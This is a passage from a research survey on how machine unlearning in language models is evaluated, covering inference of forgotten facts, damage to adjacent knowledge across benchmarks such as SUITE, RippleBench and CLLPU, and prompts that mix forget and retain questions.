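OpenAI's o4-mini then rates how strongly the subgraph supports the target, from 0 (no inference possible) to 5 (near certainty). Let $G_e$ be the subgraph for target e before unlearning, $G'_e$ the subgraph afterwards and f the rating. The effectiveness score averages the relative fall over all the targets $D_f$:

$$\text{UES}=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{e\in D_f}\frac{f(G_e,e)-f(G'_e,e)}{f(G_e,e)}.$$

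A fall from 5 to 4 gives a score of 0.2. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also compute the score when the judge sees only the target fact and the model's confidence in it.

They chose 200 target facts each for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested five unlearning methods. Each method either changed all the model's parameters or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The forget data presented the targets either as sentences or as multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The SCRUB method keeps the model close to the original on retain data and pushes it away on forget data. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the share of answers about neighbouring facts, outside the supporting subgraph, that stayed the same.

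| Model and method | Forget data | Target fact alone | With supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent (all parameters) | Sentences | 0.157 | 0.076 | 0.951 |
| Llama, gradient ascent (all parameters) | Questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 0.262 |
| Llama, NPO (LoRA) | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama, NPO (LoRA) | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
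| Qwen, SCRUB (all parameters) | Sentences | 0.609 | 0.457 | 0.739 |
| Qwen, SCRUB (all parameters) | Questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |

Supporting facts lowered the score in all 40 combinations of model, method, training type and forget data. Wei and colleagues emphasise the relative drop, which exceeded 30% in more than half of the cases. Some of these percentages are large only because the method had barely worked, as when a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as a 74% drop. The average absolute drop across the 40 combinations is about 0.09.

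Rewriting the same 200 facts as questions instead of sentences often changed the score by more than that. With gradient ascent on Llama, using questions raised the score from 0.076 to 0.622, but the model then changed most of its answers about neighbouring facts.

A few surviving facts can be enough to infer a forgotten one. After gradient ascent on sentences, Llama kept only about 26% of the original supporting facts, yet the judge's ratings fell by less than 8% on average. One model's answers became uncertain about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, but still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building. Those two facts are a good hint that the firm created the building, but they don't prove it, since a firm could be known for its work with a company without having designed every building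 the company owns. Other surviving facts are closer to paraphrases of the forgotten one. For example, a model that no longer confirmed that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers still confirmed that he worked there.

Wei and colleagues checked the judge against three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. Both rated the model's beliefs, whether or not they were true. In one example, the target was the true fact that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. A human rater gave 4 out of 5 to a chain of facts that placed the county inside one of its towns, while the judge gave a similar chain 1. An attacker who didn't already know the target was true would have little reason to trust such a chain.

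*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the unlearned model can itself infer the forgotten facts. It turns single facts into questions that need six kinds of inference, including chaining two facts and eliminating alternatives, and measures how far accuracy falls relative to the original model. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 71.9% on direct questions, 60.6% on chains and 31.4% on elimination. But indirect questions did not always reveal more remaining knowledge. Across 18 combinations of model and method, accuracy fell less on chains than on direct questions in ten and more in eight.

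Such scores are hard to interpret. A model may get a chained question wrong because unlearning damaged its reasoning, and a right answer doesn't always show that it still knows the target fact. For example, one of Qian and colleagues' questions asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" may still have forgotten that he was French.

### Sentences derived from the forget data

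Nobody can list all the facts that support the contents of a novel. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) instead generate sentences that reflect something a model learns from the forget data but don't closely resemble that data.

They first fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget data. They start each test sentence from the model's continuation of a forget sentence, then revise it repeatedly. One step changes the text to move its embedding (its numerical representation in the model) away from those of the forget data. The next has the model rephrase it, with a preference for words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely. A sentence stays in the test set if it meets three conditions:

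- Fine-tuning on the forget data makes it more likely, by at least as much as for the bottom quarter of forget sentences.
- The original model finds it reasonably fluent.
- Its average distance from its 100 nearest forget sentences is at least 1.5 times the typical distance within the forget data.

Jia and colleagues made 100 such sentences for each combination of three models and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic online comments and WMDP's biology papers. They ran NPO and RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models, and applied seven metrics to each. Three are membership inference scores (the zlib ratio, Min-K% and Min-K%++). The other four measure:

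- the likelihood of a sentence;
- how much of it an optimised prompt can make the model reproduce;
- its likelihood after an attack that partly reverses the unlearning;
- its likelihood according to an earlier layer of the model.

A metric is counted as inconsistent here if its average on the generated sentences differs from its average on the forget data by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 comparisons, or 61.1%.

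| Forget data | Generated sentences look less forgotten | Generated sentences look more forgotten | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| WMDP biology | 15 | 7 | 20 |

The evidence that metrics overstate forgetting is therefore strong for the novel and much weaker for the other two sets. The largest gap for the novel was just over two standard deviations, but a gap in these units doesn't measure how much the model still knew about the novel.

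The size of the gap also depends on how the sentences were chosen. When Jia and colleagues lowered the distance requirement from 1.5 times the typical distance to the typical distance itself, most gaps on Llama fell below one standard deviation and some were close to zero. They compare scores only after unlearning, so some of the generated sentences may have been more predictable from the start. Fine-tuning on a novel can also make sentences in a similar style more likely, even if they contain nothing from the plot. The membership scores are designed to detect exact training examples, so it is not a flaw if they differ for new sentences.

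In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 novels and real fan fiction about them, then unlearned one of the novels with NPO. The fan fiction sentences whose embeddings were furthest from the novel looked least forgotten. They regard this as a failure of the metric, because the fan fiction builds on the novel. But the fan fiction was in the training data and outside the forget set, so a reference model retrained without the novel should still learn much of what the fan fiction contains.

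### Is it a failure if the fact can still be inferred?

The data-level standard allows a forgotten fact to be inferred from the facts that remain. Suppose a company retrains its model without the sentence that names Wyatt as Camila's child but keeps the sentences about the marriage and Wyatt's father. Users of the retrained model can still infer the missing fact, and the model may too. An unlearned model that behaves the same way meets the standard.

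*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes calling the data-level aim "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the knowledge-level aim. It sets a stricter reference for unlearning, a model that was never trained on any instance of the concept.

The best argument for the data-level standard is that it leaves other people's information alone. Xavier's marriage is also a fact about him, and the company may have every right to keep the article that reports it. *DUSK* (2025) similarly argues that unlearning should remove only knowledge unique to the forget data. The standard also has a definite endpoint, at least in experiments where researchers can retrain the model. A rule that requires removing every way to recover a fact has no obvious endpoint, because people can combine a model's answers with what they already know.

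*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) applies the data-level standard to single facts, so the unlearned model should be as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without the fact. It treats a refusal to answer as a sign of success, on the grounds that a model refuses when it doesn't know. This is valid only if the model can't infer the answer. In the family example, the retrained model might correctly name Wyatt, so a refusal would not match the reference.

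The case for the knowledge-level standard starts with what the requester wants. If the novelist asks a company to remove her diagnosis and its model still tells people that she injects insulin every day, she hasn't got what she wanted, even if a retrained model would do the same. The standard also suits dangerous knowledge, because an attacker can easily ask two questions instead of one. Requesters also can't be expected to know which training examples taught a model a fact. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) proposes letting them name the knowledge itself, such as a breed of dog, and leaving the retain set unspecified. This makes requests easier to write, but the developer must then decide what counts as knowledge of the breed and what counts as general knowledge of dogs.

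Jia and colleagues accept that both aims are legitimate. They say their test is unnecessary when the goal is to delete exact data points, as in privacy requests about personally identifiable information. But they also cite GDPR compliance as a reason to remove derived knowledge. Privacy requests can involve either aim, so the purpose of a request doesn't always determine which standard applies.

The data-level defence is most convincing when the supporting facts come from sources the requester has no claim to. It is much weaker when they come from the same private letter as the target fact and remain in the model only because the company left them out of the forget set.

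### The cost of removing the supporting facts

A company that adopts the knowledge-level standard could add every supporting fact to the forget set, but the set would grow quickly. Suppose the model stores each family tie in both directions, such as "Camila's husband is Xavier" and "Xavier's wife is Camila." It then stores six facts about how Camila, Xavier and Wyatt are related, and each one either states that Wyatt is Camila's child or helps someone infer it.

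If the couple also has a daughter, Ada, there are twelve facts, and each is part of some route to the target. For example, if Ada is Camila's child and Wyatt's sister, Wyatt is probably Camila's child as well. In general, a family of n people, made up of two parents and their shared children, has n(n − 1) such facts.

Blocking the inference requires removing fewer facts. It is enough to remove the 2(n − 1) facts that link Wyatt to the rest of the family, in both directions.

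| People in the family | Facts in the original request | Smallest set that blocks the inference | Every supporting fact and the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

In a family of four, forgetting the largest set erases every relationship to hide one. Forgetting the smallest set erases half of them, but the company must know all the relevant facts and rules to choose that set.

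An evaluation may not detect this loss. *GONE* (2026), a later benchmark, tests for leaks with chains of two and three facts but takes its retain facts from relations unconnected to the forgotten one. A method that erased the fact of the marriage along with the target fact might score no lower on such a retention test.

More than one small set will usually work. For more than half of the facts in EDU-RELAT, Wu and colleagues' search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. In the family of four, the company could hide the target by removing Wyatt's ties to his parents and sister, or by removing Camila's ties to her husband and children. Both sets contain six facts, so the company can't choose between them by size.

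## How is damage to adjacent knowledge measured?

If a company erases Camila's marriage from a model to hide her child, it needs a retention test that can detect that the marriage is missing. The usual choice is a general test such as MMLU, but its average score can hide a loss in one subject, as it did with virology after unlearning on WMDP. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to guessing (25%) in an average-sized subject, one of MMLU's 57, its overall score falls by only about 0.6 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. When the target is one person or event, MMLU may have no questions about anything close to it.

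### Loss by distance from the target

In *RippleBench* (2025), Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues replace the single retention score with a curve. Let U(θ, c) be a model's accuracy on questions about a concept c, with θ for the original model and θ′ for the unlearned one. The *ripple effect* at distance x from the target is the average loss of accuracy over all concepts c′ at that distance:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big].$$

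The model Claude Sonnet 4 named the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic, and Claude wrote five questions per article. This produced 352,961 different questions for the test.

They then tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. All eight lost the most accuracy on subjects near the target. In nearly all of them, accuracy moved back toward the original model's as subjects got further from the target, but at different rates. ELM's accuracy rose smoothly, while GradDiff and TAR, a method designed to withstand tampering, stayed well below the original model even on distant subjects. Earlier work had tested the same methods on MMLU and reported little loss.

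The curve doesn't show where the target knowledge ends and adjacent knowledge begins. A large loss on the smallpox virus might be a success for one request and over-forgetting for another, and Rinberg and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. The distance measure is also crude. For example, the article it ranks closest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name.

The unlearned models did much worse on WMDP's own questions than on new questions about the same topics, possibly because the new questions, which come from Wikipedia, cover more elementary facts. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppressed only the exact items used in training, but this is doubtful because the methods do not normally train on those items.

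A model can also answer an ordinary question correctly but fail it when the prompt mentions the forgotten subject. In *RA²* (2026), Ling, Xiao and colleagues placed a WMDP example before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. Accuracy for an RMU model fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, close to guessing. An RMU model could name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface about biosecurity. Ling and colleagues propose a method, also called RA², that moves the model's representations of forget texts towards those of nearby retain texts, whereas RMU moves them in a random direction. The RA² model scored almost the same as the RMU model on ordinary MMLU questions, but its accuracy fell less when the WMDP examples were added, from 56.6% to 43.0%.

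### Four kinds of closeness

Knowledge can be adjacent to a target in several ways. Suppose the target is the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, in which a space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch. A retention test could include questions that are close to it by:

- **topic**, such as one about the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*;
- **entity**, such as the year in which *Challenger* first flew;
- **sentence form**, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, which resembles a question about how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart;
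- **shared words**, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor.

Older benchmarks mostly define adjacent knowledge by topic and entity. TOFU tests the model on questions about other authors, and RWKU finds related knowledge by following links between Wikipedia pages. The dataset in *Opt-Out* has 20 target entities and 144 neighbouring ones, with 90,954 retain samples about the neighbours.

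In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) tested whether sentence form also matters. Their forget set contained 150 questions about ten famous people. They compared three neighbour sets: questions about people in the same profession as the target, questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the target's, and questions about unrelated people that have the same form as those in the forget set. For example, "When was Nelson Mandela born?" belongs to the third set if "When was J.K. Rowling born?" is in the forget set.

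To measure form, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\text{edits}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

Two questions count as having the same form if their similarity is at least 0.75. Questions in the profession and linked-people sets had to score 0.4 or less against the forget questions, so that shared form couldn't explain their losses.

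Chang and Lee adjusted the training so that the model forgot the target to a similar degree under every method. IDK trains the model to reply "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the true answer. The table shows the percentage of its original score that the model lost on each set, calculated from the scores in their paper. Each score averages word overlap, similarity of meaning, the probability of the right answer and factual agreement.

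| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form | TOFU, other authors | TOFU, same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| IDK | 72 | 74 | 77 | 71 | 64 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 | 55 | 42 |

In the tests with real people, scores fell most on the questions of the same form under all four methods. Chang and Lee write that the same happened on TOFU, but their scores show the reverse for three methods and a tie for NPO. Each TOFU neighbour set has only 34 questions, so these results are weak evidence either way.

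The form of a question is also hard to separate from the kind of fact it requests. The answer to "When was X born?" is always a birth date, so the model may have lost some of its general ability to recall birth dates. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, performance still fell 2 to 9 percentage points more on those from the same-form set, which suggests that the exact wording is not the whole cause.

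#### Which neighbours protect the others?

Chang and Lee then added each neighbour set to the training as retain data. They used two retention losses: ordinary training on the correct answers, and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The table shows the scores for the two losses in that order, averaged over the four unlearning methods.

| Retain data | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
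|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.28 |
| Linked people | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.25 |
| Same form | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.32 |
| Original model | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Training on questions of the same form protected that set best with both losses, and with the penalty it also protected the other two sets best. No choice of retain data came close to restoring the original scores, and training on people in the same profession barely protected even that profession. An evaluator who compared only the three retain sets could miss how much damage remained under all of them.

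### The *Challenger* disaster in SUITE

A newer benchmark, SUITE, tests all four kinds of closeness around the same target. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built it around four topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They used a language model to extract 25 facts per topic, then checked the facts with another model and by hand.

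They ask for each fact in three ways. A *direct* question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after lift-off *Challenger* broke apart. A *reverse* question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. An *indirect* question leaves out the topic's name and relies on other knowledge, such as how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Each question has 15 variants, ten of them paraphrases and five with a blank to fill. A fact counts as known if the model answers any variant correctly.

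The retain questions about related subjects fall into 16 tiers, numbered 0 to 15. Tier 0 contains other facts about the shuttle *Challenger*. The next tiers cover similar subjects, such as the shuttle *Columbia* and its loss. More distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Separate sets test sentence form, shared words and general knowledge. The Usain Bolt and Challenger Deep questions above come from SUITE. The training data include different questions from tiers 0 to 10 and from the three separate sets, but no indirect questions and nothing from tiers 11 to 15.

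#### How the verdict changes with the test

To compare SUITE with a coarser design, Peleg and colleagues built LKF*, which imitates LKF, an earlier benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. LKF* has only direct forget questions and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. They used it to train Llama 3.2 3B with six unlearning methods, then tested the resulting models with both designs. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea", and JensUn++ is the team's new version of it. All figures in the table are percentages.

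| Method | Known: direct | Known: direct or indirect | Known: any form | Other shuttle facts | Same sentence form | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 | 16 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 34 | 56 |
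| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 70 |

After RMU, the model correctly answers direct questions about only 4% of the facts, or one of 25. If a fact counts as known when the model correctly answers any form of question about it, all 25 are still known. GradDiff removes the facts far more thoroughly, but the model's accuracy on other facts about the shuttle falls from 44% to 0%, while its MMLU score falls only from 58.0 to 56.8.

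The "any form" figures may overstate how much knowledge survives, because all 25 reverse questions about a topic have the same answer. A model that has lost the details but still associates shuttle disasters with *Challenger* could answer all of them correctly. This matters most for NPO and PDU, which leave about a quarter of the facts known on direct and indirect questions, so most of their apparent failure to unlearn comes from reverse questions. RMU's failure is much more certain, since 80% of the facts survive even when reverse questions are excluded.

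RMU appears to have learned to react to the capitalized word "Challenger". When Peleg and colleagues asked the RMU model ten harmless questions containing the word, it replied with gibberish to all ten, including one about the Dodge car of that name. When they wrote "challenger" in lowercase, it gave plausible answers and correctly named Dodge. This would explain why the model fails on harmless questions about Challenger Deep but still answers questions about the disaster that don't use the name.

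The retention test in LKF* has a different weakness, which is that its questions are reworded from the training data. The model trained with NPO scored 76.5% on those questions, compared with 27.7% for the original model, because it had learned the answers through the retention loss. On new questions from the same five tiers, it scored 20.8%, compared with 36.0% for the original model. The same training run therefore appears to add knowledge or remove it, depending on whether the test questions come from the training data.

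Even SUITE's overall retention score can fall only slightly when knowledge close to the target is badly damaged. The published averages imply about 650 retain questions, of which 25 are in tier 0, the tier closest to the target. After training with JensUn++ on LKF*, the model answered none of those 25 correctly, yet its overall score fell only from 51.1% to 47.1%. Asked for the year of *Challenger*'s first flight, it replied that it could not verify the information. An evaluator has to score tier 0 separately to detect this damage.

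#### Training on the finer data

Peleg and colleagues next ran the same methods on SUITE's training data. The table compares the results with those from LKF*, both measured on SUITE's test.

| Method | Known, any form: LKF* → SUITE | Known, direct or indirect: LKF* → SUITE | Overall retention: LKF* → SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
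| NPO | 96 → 12 | 28 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 → 36 | 24 → 20 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 80 → 68 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

For GradDiff, the share of known facts falls from 16% to 4% and retention rises from 23.8% to 45.2%. RMU still fails to forget. The paper says forgetting and retention both improve for every method except RMU, but NPO's retention falls slightly.

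Some of the improvement in forgetting comes from the reverse questions in SUITE's training data, which LKF*'s training data lack. NPO's large gain is mostly on reverse questions, where its rate of known facts fell from 92% to 0%. PDU hardly improved on direct and indirect questions.

GradDiff was also trained more gently on SUITE than on LKF*. Its learning rate was ten times lower, and its retention loss had twice the weight of its forgetting loss, whereas the two were equal on LKF*. This could account for part of its higher retention. NPO offers a closer comparison, because Peleg and colleagues also ran it on SUITE with equal loss weights and almost the same learning rate as on LKF*. In that run, known facts fell from 96% to 16%, but retention also fell, from 40.8% to 33.1%. The finer data alone therefore did not improve NPO's retention.

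To find out which retain data mattered, the team removed one type at a time while training JensUn++. Overall retention fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without the sentence-form questions, to 49.5% without the shared-word questions and to 50.0% without general knowledge. The order agrees with Chang and Lee's emphasis on sentence form, but the differences are small. Without the shared-word questions, accuracy on shared words rose from 62% to 68%. The team suggests that tier 0 already supplies harmless uses of "Challenger". They didn't report a run without tier 0, so the experiment can't show how much retention of the other shuttle facts depends on it.

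The order in which a model sees the data also matters. SUITE's training data pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same type, so the model can't tell them apart by format alone. Without this pairing, the share of known facts rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff and from 36% to 72% for PDU.

#### JensUn++

JensUn++ teaches the model to refuse in a full sentence, which for Llama is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." A model that has learned to refuse only at the start of its reply may still complete an answer once it has begun one. JensUn++ therefore starts only half of its forget examples with the refusal. In the other half, the first few tokens of the true answer come before the refusal, and short insertions are more common than long ones. Training without these insertions left 48% of the *Challenger* facts known, compared with 0% for the full method.

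On retain questions, the method penalises any difference between the new model's predictions and the original's. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon},$$

where L_f and L_r are the forgetting and retention losses, g_f and g_r are their gradients with respect to the model's output scores, and ε is a tiny constant. Early in training, the forgetting gradient is much larger than the retention gradient. The factor α shrinks it to about the same size, so forgetting doesn't overwhelm retention.

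After Llama was trained to forget all four topics in sequence, JensUn++ left 3% of the target facts intact and JensUn left 14%. JensUn++ lowered overall retention from 53.2% to 51.6%. Retention fell more in the tier closest to the forgotten topics, from 44.0% to 38.7%. With Ministral 3B, retention in that tier fell from 38.7% to 29.3%.

These are good results, but the team that proposed JensUn++ also designed the benchmark. The team chose each method's settings by their scores on the *Challenger* test, including the indirect questions, so results on the other three topics are fairer evidence. After the last of the four topics, the Llama model knew none of the facts from the first three and 12% of those about the Spears conservatorship. The test and training data also cover the same 25 facts per topic and mostly the same types of retain question, so training on SUITE prepares a model for much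 of the test. Peleg and colleagues tried unfamiliar forget questions, including French and Spanish ones and role play, and these raised the share of known facts by at most two percentage points. It is still unknown whether the results extend beyond four topics with 25 facts each.

### A boundary between languages

Language can also separate what a model should forget from what it should keep. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin et al., 2026) presents CLLPU, a benchmark in ten languages with two kinds of request. In the *common-goal* setting, the model should forget a fact in every language. In the *language-conditioned* setting, it should forget the fact in one language and still state it in the other nine. Shao and colleagues regard this second request as a stress test of how far forgetting spreads. It does not correspond to deleting data, since the model must keep the knowledge.

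Each target topic has a matched neighbour. Hurricane Helene is paired with Hurricane Milton, and the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics with the closing ceremony. The facts are paired too, so a question about one hurricane's damage has a counterpart about the other's. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B 800 such pairs of facts in all ten languages, then ran six unlearning methods in one language at a time and tested the model in every language.

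The table gives average ROUGE-L scores in the language-conditioned setting, where only the first column should be low. The two remaining methods, modified versions of NPO and SimNPO, gave similar results.

| Method | Target, unlearning language | Target, other languages | Neighbour, unlearning language | Neighbour, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.802 |
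| Gradient ascent | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.157 |
| GradDiff | 0.050 | 0.179 | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.038 | 0.097 | 0.761 | 0.327 |
| SimNPO | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.807 | 0.346 |

No method confined its forgetting to the language it trained on. A method that did so would have kept a score near 0.807 for the target in the other languages, but the best score was 0.179. NPO and SimNPO also damaged knowledge of neighbouring topics in a way that a test in one language would miss. They kept most of this knowledge in the language they trained on, but less than half of it in the others. Retain data in one language evidently did little to protect knowledge in the rest.

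In the common-goal setting, all six methods averaged lower target scores in the other languages than the 0.208 scored by a retrained model that never learned the target facts. This suggests that, by the data-level standard, they removed more than enough on average. Shao and colleagues instead describe forgetting as incomplete, because target scores were higher in the other languages than in the unlearning language. Some individual cases did fail. After GradDiff ran in Bengali, the target score in English was still 0.519, while unlearning in English lowered the Bengali score to 0.009.

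CLLPU also shows how a general test can miss damage to adjacent knowledge. Belebele, a multilingual multiple-choice reading test, supplies a passage with each question, so a model can do well by reading it even if it can no longer recall the facts. After gradient ascent in the language-conditioned setting, the model had lost most of its knowledge of the neighbouring topics in every column of the table, but its Belebele accuracy was 0.787, close to the original 0.809.

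Retained knowledge was also more sensitive to wording than forgotten knowledge. When Shao and colleagues reworded the questions, target scores changed by less than four percentage points, but scores on neighbouring topics in the unlearning language fell by as much as 20.7 points. As with NPO on LKF*, a test that reuses the training questions would overstate what the model has kept.

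## What happens when one question needs both forgotten and retained knowledge?

Nearly every test described so far keeps its forget questions and retain questions in separate lists, but users can mix the two in a single message. Someone might ask about two novelists when only one of them has asked to be forgotten, or ask a medical question about a toxin that could also be used as a weapon.

Thaker and colleagues found the two-list design in 82% of the 72 papers they surveyed. They also found that almost half of the papers used one of five benchmarks, and that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Papers that used one of the five had over 80% of the citations, so a flaw in a few sets of questions can affect much of the field.

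### Telling the two lists apart

When forget and retain questions are in separate lists, a system can score well without forgetting anything, by recognising forget questions and answering them badly. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the multiple-choice questions in each list, and guessing gives 25%. An engineer adds a classifier that flags 95% of the forget questions and 2% of the retain questions, and makes the system guess on every flagged question. Accuracy on forget questions falls to 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 25 = 26.8%, while accuracy on retain questions stays at 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 25 = 59.3%. The system would get excellent unlearning scores with the model's parameters unchanged.

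Thaker and colleagues built a crude system of this kind for TOFU. Their filter searches each question and answer for the full name of an author in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every forget question in the 2-author and 10-author splits and 99.7% in the 20-author split, where one pair gave only a last name. It blocked no retain questions. This works because TOFU's question-answer pairs almost always contain the author's full name, but outside the benchmark, people share names, and users can describe a person without naming them.

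A published method had a less obvious version of the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, proposed ECO, which leaves the model's parameters alone and trains a classifier to estimate the probability p(x) that a prompt x concerns the target. If that probability reaches a threshold τ, ECO corrupts the prompt's embeddings e, the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model h:

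$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}h(\text{Corrupt}(e)) & \text{if } p(x)\ge\tau,\\ h(e) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For WMDP, the first version of ECO trained its classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget data. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to rely on a line that the testing software adds before each question to name its topic. The MMLU topics generally included the word "college" and the WMDP topics did not, so the classifier could separate the two benchmarks perfectly. Without that line, its accuracy was 37%, which is worse than chance.

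In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues train the WMDP classifier on a synthetic substitute for the forget set and use the real one only for evaluation. This answers the objection that the classifier was trained on test data. For TOFU, they still train the classifier on the whole forget set, arguing that it fully captures the unlearning target.

Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. It lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, close to RMU's 31.2%, but lowered cybersecurity accuracy only to 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU. When they trained it on WMDP's articles instead, it distinguished the two lists of questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look so different from multiple-choice questions.

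Some researchers train on a benchmark's test questions even when it provides separate training questions. Thaker and colleagues found this in papers that claimed success on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

Thaker and colleagues accept that filters may work better in practice than changing the parameters, at least when users can reach the model only through a company's service. But anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out, and a filter doesn't help a person who wants her data removed. Thaker and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and would call suppressing a general topic "censorship" or "alignment".

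### Two questions in one prompt

ECO gives each prompt a single label, but no single label is correct for a prompt that contains both a forget question and a retain question. Thaker and colleagues made such prompts from TOFU. One asks for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, who is in the forget set, and then for the name of an author born in Accra in 1953, who is not. A retrained reference model got only the second name right, as it should, so the task is possible.

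The unlearned models handled it badly. A model trained with preference optimisation, which teaches it to prefer refusals, refused to answer either part. ECO treated the whole prompt as a retain question and named both authors, including the one it was supposed to hide. Across the full set of joined questions, both methods more often treated the whole prompt as a forget question than as a retain question. Both scored much lower on the retained half than on the same questions asked alone. Gradient ascent scored nearly the same in both conditions, although it had the lowest score of the three on the retain questions alone.

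#### BLUR

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the same researchers, turned this idea into a benchmark called BLUR. (An optimisation method for unlearning has the same name.) They drew on four sources:

- **TOFU:** 400 forget questions, each followed by one about a retained author.
- **Who's Harry Potter:** 200 new questions about the novels, each joined to one about another fiction series.
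- **WMDP:** biology and chemistry questions, rewritten without their answer options and joined to questions about college subjects such as astronomy and sociology.
- **RWKU:** 1,702 questions about its famous people, each joined to one about an unrelated subject, such as a film or a car brand.

Hu and colleagues score answers to joined questions by ROUGE-L recall. They take the original model's answer to the retain question alone and measure the share of its words that reappear, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer to the joined question. If the original answer has 20 words and five of them reappear in order, the score is 0.25. The table shows the scores for the retain question asked alone and then as half of a joined question. "KL" marks methods that add a penalty when the unlearned model's predictions on retain data differ from the original model's.

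| Method | TOFU | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.323 / 0.308 | 0.311 / 0.142 | 0.234 / 0.056 | 0.249 / 0.092 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.586 / 0.384 | 0.303 / 0.147 | 0.287 / 0.080 | 0.258 / 0.094 |
| NPO | 0.523 / 0.299 | 0.302 / 0.151 | 0.188 / 0.057 | 0.191 / 0.053 |
| NPO + KL | 0.572 / 0.359 | 0.296 / 0.140 | 0.196 / 0.032 | 0.212 / 0.058 |
| SCRUB | 0.484 / 0.277 | 0.256 / 0.104 | 0.334 / 0.104 | 0.333 / 0.109 |

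Every score fell when the questions were together. The smallest drop was for gradient ascent on TOFU, which agrees with the earlier experiment.

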